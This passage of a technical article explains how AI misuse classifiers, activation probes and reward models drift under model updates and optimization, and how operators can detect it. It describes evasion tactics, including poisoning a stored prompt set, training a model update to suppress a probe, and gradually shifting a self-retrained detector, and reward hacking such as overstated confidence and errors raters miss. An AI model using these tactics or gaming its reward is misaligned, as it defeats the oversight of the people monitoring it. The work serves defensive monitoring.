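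An AUC can't show whether a fixed threshold still works. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested fixed thresholds directly. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model and kept the probe and threshold.

Shire and Kim saw the largest change when they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version. The false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. False positives at least doubled in eight of nine tests on updates of base models, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. A company would rarely make that change to a product in use. Shire and Kim also tested four more realistic updates, from one released chat model to the next.

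| Update | False positive rate, relative to before | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama 8B, 3 to 3.1 | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen 7B, 2 to 2.5 | 1.0 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi mini, 3 to 3.5 | 1.2 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

The Mistral update halved the probe's sensitivity without any noticeable loss in ranking. Flags on harmless requests would also fall by more than 90%, a change the operator would probably notice but could easily see as an improvement.

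An update changed the average and spread of the scores, and in 90% of the later tests those two numbers accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The clinical equivalent is a model whose calibration intercept and slope have changed while its AUC has not. A similarly small correction works for the classifier. The operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moves the threshold until the model again flags 1% of them. In the nine tests on base models, this brought the false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels.

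Stored prompts can also show whether a correction is needed. Shire and Kim estimated the new false positive rate from the average and spread of the scores on those prompts. Across many layers of the models, this check caught 92% of cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and passed 90% of the others. A check for a large fall in AUC caught 2% of the same cases. A KS test on the same scores caught more of them but passed only 54% of the others. None of these checks measures sensitivity, which requires stored harmful prompts as well.

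However, a probe's ranking doesn't always survive a model update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, but often lost accuracy after fine-tuning. None of the updates in Shire and Kim's main comparison damaged a probe by Duan's criteria, which use AUC. The two studies used different updates, and Duan tested several kinds of safety monitor, some of which may depend on less stable features than a detector of harmful prompts does.

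Duan recommends a repair called realignment, which uses unlabeled text to learn a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. Realignment restored the ranking in every case that needed repair. But Shire and Kim found that one common form of it left the false positive rate far from its target in all 27 of their tests, so an operator who realigns a probe should check the threshold afterward.

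### Changes that nobody announced

An operator that rents a classifier, unlike one that updates its own, may not know when to check it for drift. Many researchers measure toxic language with Perspective API, which Google retrains from time to time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored language models' outputs from an established benchmark with the API's then-current version. The ranking of the models changed, although the text was the same. If a company applies a fixed threshold to scores from such a service, each retraining could make its filter stricter or looser.

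Even the wording of an instruction can change which errors a model makes. Hu asked language models to answer (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap switched the model's main type of error between too many false alarms and too many misses. A programmer tidying a prompt template could cause the same reversal.

A moderation system can fail even when its classifier works. In March 2022, The Verge reported on an internal document about such a failure in Facebook's News Feed, which is supposed to demote content that its systems identify as harmful or misleading. Engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had marked as misleading were getting up to 30% more views because the feed was failing to demote them. The engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge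 faded and returned several times before they fixed the bug, which dated from 2019, on March 11, 2022. Meta confirmed the fault but said it had caused only small, temporary increases in its internal metrics. Monitoring the classifiers' scores would not have revealed this failure, because it occurred after scoring.

Anthropic disclosed a comparable case in September 2025, though it involved Claude's answers rather than a safety classifier. Three infrastructure bugs had made some answers worse since August. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem users were reporting. A similar fault in a misuse classifier would be harder to find, because users don't report misses.

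### How attackers differ from patients

Attackers try different wordings, keep those that get past the filter and share them, so harmful requests shift toward the kinds it detects least reliably. The mix of patients on a ward may also change, but not because a sepsis score misses some of them, since patients don't choose their symptoms to get a low score.

Suppose the 700 harmful requests that reach the hypothetical misuse classifier each day are divided equally among ten wordings. The classifier catches 93% of requests in nine of the wordings and 20% in the tenth, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. If everyone switched to the tenth wording, sensitivity would fall to 20%, even though no wording was new.

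A misuse classifier's past error rate is not an upper limit on its future error rate. An audit can show with high confidence that the classifier missed 14% of harmful requests last month, but applying that figure to next month assumes that the requests will be similar. This assumption is often roughly true for patients in clinical medicine, but attackers will build on the requests that got through, which can raise the miss rate.

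Attackers can also repeat a request until it succeeds. If the filter caught 86% of attempts, each independently, someone who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once. But they would also typically trigger eight or nine flags, which makes the account much easier to detect than any single request. An operator can therefore measure how many misusers it catches as well as how many harmful requests.

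Retraining gives attackers another way to evade a detector. Piet and colleagues assumed in their experiment that attackers were unaware of the detector and did not adapt to it. An attacker who knew that a detector was retrained on its own labels could send many mild requests in wording that the detector passes, wait for it to learn to treat that wording as harmless, and then use the same wording for more harmful requests.

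Stored test prompts are also vulnerable to contamination. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of supposedly harmless prompts with harmful ones that scored very high. After they reset the threshold on that set, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts, because the threshold is meant to flag the top 1% of the set and the harmful prompts now filled that top 1%. An operator should therefore control who can add to the set and have people check its highest-scoring prompts.

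In another experiment by Shire and Kim, the attacker controlled the model update and trained the new model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. This worked for one of the three categories tested, in three of five attempts. The overall AUC and estimated false positive rate looked normal. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category revealed every successful attack, because sensitivity had fallen sharply in the targeted category. But Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker has yet tried to evade it.

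## Drift in reward models

Attackers search for wordings that a misuse classifier misses. Training a language model with a reward model similarly favors answers that the reward model overrates. It reinforces any answer that gets a high score, so the overrated ones become more common.

### Calibration on pairs of answers

To build a reward model, developers usually sample two answers to each of many prompts from a starting language model and ask people which is better. The reward model gives every answer a score s, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted preference:

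P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the usual training rule, which is to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected). The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

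Only differences between a reward model's scores have meaning. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a single score doesn't correspond to an absolute risk as a sepsis score might. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) treated single scores from a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as absolute by putting them through the sigmoid. The answers' predicted chance of being correct averaged 90%, but only 47% of them were correct.

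An analyst therefore has to check calibration on pairs. *SuperHF* (2023) sorts test pairs into bins by score difference and compares the share of pairs in which people preferred the higher-scoring answer with the sigmoid curve. For example, a score gap of 2 predicts 88% agreement. If people agree with the reward model on only 70% of fresh pairs with that gap, the calibration slope there is

logit(0.70) / 2 = 0.85 / 2 = 0.42

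The reward model is overconfident. With the same slope, a gap of 4 would mean 84% agreement instead of the predicted 98%. The formula needs no intercept, because the choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary. If A is always the answer shown first, a nonzero intercept means that people favor one position over the other.

Pairs also avoid the problem of rare true cases, because every comparison has a winner. With 500 comparisons at a gap of 2, the 95% confidence interval around 70% agreement is 66% to 74%, which gives a slope between about 0.33 and 0.52. By comparison, the hypothetical misuse classifier needed about 286,000 labeled requests for a calibration curve.

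### How optimization causes drift

Developers next train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

objective = average score − λ × KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as KL grows. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs to train and test smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

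The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold gain followed

gain = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues describe two main reasons why true quality can fall behind a proxy's score. The first is noise. If the score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance as quality, choosing answers that score 2 points higher improves quality by only 1 point on average. Such noise shrinks the gain but can't reverse it. The second reason, which probably explains why quality declines, is that optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

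Stated confidence is another feature that reward models overrate. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a low (0 to 3) or a high (7 to 10) confidence rating to otherwise identical answers. Reward models consistently gave higher scores to the version with the high rating, even for answers that people had rejected. The language models in the study also stated high confidence more often after training on preferences.

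As a language model is trained, its answers change, so the reward model scores a different mix of cases. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model learns the best fit to the starting model's answers, which is generally not the best fit to a later model's. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers doesn't remove the difference. They propose retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current model is more likely to write. On a summarization task, their method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model.

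It is unclear how much of that gain came from the reweighting. The researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so even a ratio of a million becomes about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent model instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison, the new penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement from the full method.

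### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested whether new prompts or new answers reduce a reward model's performance more. They used one DeBERTa-based reward model and a set of English texts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

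| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the answer people preferred got the higher score. Changing the answers did much more harm than changing the prompts. If the reward model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or about 87% for the English summaries and 86% for the translated ones. Accuracy would then have fallen by almost 7 points while confidence barely changed.

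LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they made few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With many changes, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration was better than on the original text. By then the summaries were close to nonsense, so the human preferences may no longer have applied. The effect of optimization is probably closer to that of a few changes, because the answers remain fluent and look familiar. But neither translated text nor random word changes closely resemble what a language model learns to write during training, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

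Calibration can also differ from one prompt to the next. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) used a reference model to sample 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, scored them with a reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness, and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. For most prompts the two did not match, and the size of the mismatch varied by prompt.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning in that study. An answer's calibrated score is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. The test therefore shows that a gap of 2 points can be large for one prompt and small for another, but it doesn't measure how often people would agree with the reward model.

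A single calibration slope can hide differences in human agreement between types of prompt. Suppose that, among pairs of responses with a reward gap of 2, people agree with the reward model on 85% of factual pairs and 55% of creative-writing pairs. With equal numbers of each, overall agreement is 70% and the slope is 0.42. The separate slopes are 0.87 and 0.10, so the reward model is nearly calibrated on factual pairs but almost uninformative on creative-writing pairs.

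### Current reward models and AI judges

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that overoptimization persists across the main training methods, including those without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the limit on KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

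More data therefore permits only slightly more optimization. Doubling M adds 0.7 to log M, which allows about 0.7 more KL. In best-of-n sampling, this is like choosing from 200 answers instead of 100. The formula matched the measured peaks closely, although for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well.

Many developers now use a language model as a judge instead of a model that outputs only a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges for creative writing and used them to train other models. The gold reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. One model, trained with a judge that reasons before it answers, reached a gold rating of 803 Elo points during training and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 85% of the time.

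Accuracy on fixed data would not have identified the best judge for training a writer. One judge agreed with the gold labels on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size, yet writers trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

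These ratings all come from the gold judge, which may be flawed. In one of the runs it rated highly, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When a different AI judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from training with immediate-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with chance.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration during training, using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a small model for 100 steps with their own company's judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They had calibrated the judge on answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. Over 25,600 answers, its ECE was 0.074, against 0.141 for a similar judge that used the underlying language model's ordinary output probabilities. The company judge's average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points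 below the true accuracy throughout training and showed no sign of growing overconfidence.

In a second run on problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Both errors are in the direction expected from a changed base rate. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct, so the judge should overestimate correctness on harder problems and underestimate it on easier ones. A hundred steps is a short run, so the stable gap is limited evidence about longer training.

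### Checking calibration at each checkpoint

Temporal validation tests a frozen clinical model on later patients. A reward model can be tested the same way, on answers from later versions of the language model, which developers save as checkpoints during training. Standard benchmarks are a poor substitute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that reward models with higher accuracy on one of them, RewardBench 2, tended to improve the language model less. The paper recommends testing on prompts similar to those used in training.

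At each checkpoint, the developer can collect two sets of human comparisons on prompts kept out of training. In the first set, both answers come from the current checkpoint, to test whether the reward model can still rank the answers it is now scoring. In the second set, one answer comes from the current checkpoint and the other from the starting model, to test whether the apparent progress is real. The people comparing the answers should not know which model wrote which.

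The results might look like this hypothetical run, in which the first set contains only pairs with a score gap of 2.

| Training step | Accuracy on current pairs | Slope | Predicted win rate over starting model | Human win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.69 | 75% | 68% | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 70% | 0.42 | 88% | 71% | 17 points |
| 3,000 | 60% | 0.20 | 95% | 63% | 32 points |

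The predicted win rate is the average of sigmoid(s_current − s_start) over the second set. It rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would keep training. The human win rate peaks around step 2,000 and later falls from 71% to 63%, a drop of about 2.7 standard errors with 500 comparisons in each set. The slope has already dropped to 0.69 by step 1,000, when people still see clear improvement, so it gives an earlier warning than the human win rate.

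A real test should include random pairs, pairs with a chosen score gap, and extra pairs from the top of the score range. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review, notes that reward models can become miscalibrated at high scores because most of the starting model's outputs score low. The usual remedy is to have people compare new answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes this procedure and states that its aim was better calibration at high scores.

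Developers can also label mainly the answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does something similar for a model that proposes improvements to other models. It splits a proposal's real gain into the predicted gain and the prediction's bias, and periodically carries out highly rated proposals to measure their real gain. This finds overrated proposals efficiently, but developers can't estimate average accuracy from a sample of only the top scores.

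### What a slope correction can change

Multiplying all scores by 0.42 corrects the overconfidence in the first example. A gap of 2 becomes about 0.85, which predicts 70% agreement. The corrected probabilities are useful for deciding which pairs to send to people, or for combining the reward model's score with another score.

Like any recalibration, the correction keeps the ranking of answers, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same ones. If a confident wrong answer outscores a hesitant correct one before the correction, it will still do so afterward, but by a smaller margin.

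The correction can affect reinforcement learning even though it doesn't affect best-of-n. In the objective above, multiplying the scores by 0.42 has the same effect as making the KL penalty about 2.4 times as strong, so the language model stays closer to its starting point. This may prevent some overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. The correction has no effect in training methods that divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, because the division cancels it.

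Changing which answer a reward model prefers requires retraining it. Leng and colleagues retrained one on answers with random confidence ratings, teaching it to prefer high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. It then preferred the less confident version of a bad answer. On school mathematics problems, a language model trained with the retrained reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.4 percentage points lower than one trained with the original, and was slightly more accurate.

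### Human preference as the reference

All of these checks use human preference as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues warn that people may choose answers that only appear to do what they want, and their experiment couldn't capture this because the labels came from a model. If a language model learns to write errors that neither the reward model nor the raters detect, accuracy and slope will stay high at every checkpoint while the answers get worse.

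Tasks with known answers offer a partial check. The developer can give raters pairs in which one answer has a planted error and measure how often they choose the other. If raters catch 90% of planted errors at the first checkpoint and 70% at a later one, the answers have become more persuasive or the raters less careful. This test suits mathematics and programming but is harder to build for advice or essays, where people may reasonably disagree about what counts as an error.

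Even honest disagreement among raters limits how well a reward model can predict their choices. Balashankar and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters often agreed with each other less than 77% of the time on the kinds of data used in their own study. Careless choices also lower the measured slope. If a tenth of raters' choices became random, 88% agreement would fall to 84% and a slope of 1.00 would fall to 0.84, even though the reward model and the answers had not changed.

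To separate changes in the raters or their instructions from drift in the reward model, the developer can mix some pairs from the first checkpoint into every later round. The answers and scores for these pairs are fixed, so if agreement on them falls from 88% to 80%, the raters or their instructions have changed. That change probably also explains part of any fall on the new pairs. If agreement stays at 88% on the old pairs but drops to 70% on the new ones, the reward model is probably failing on the new answers, unless those answers are also harder for people to judge.
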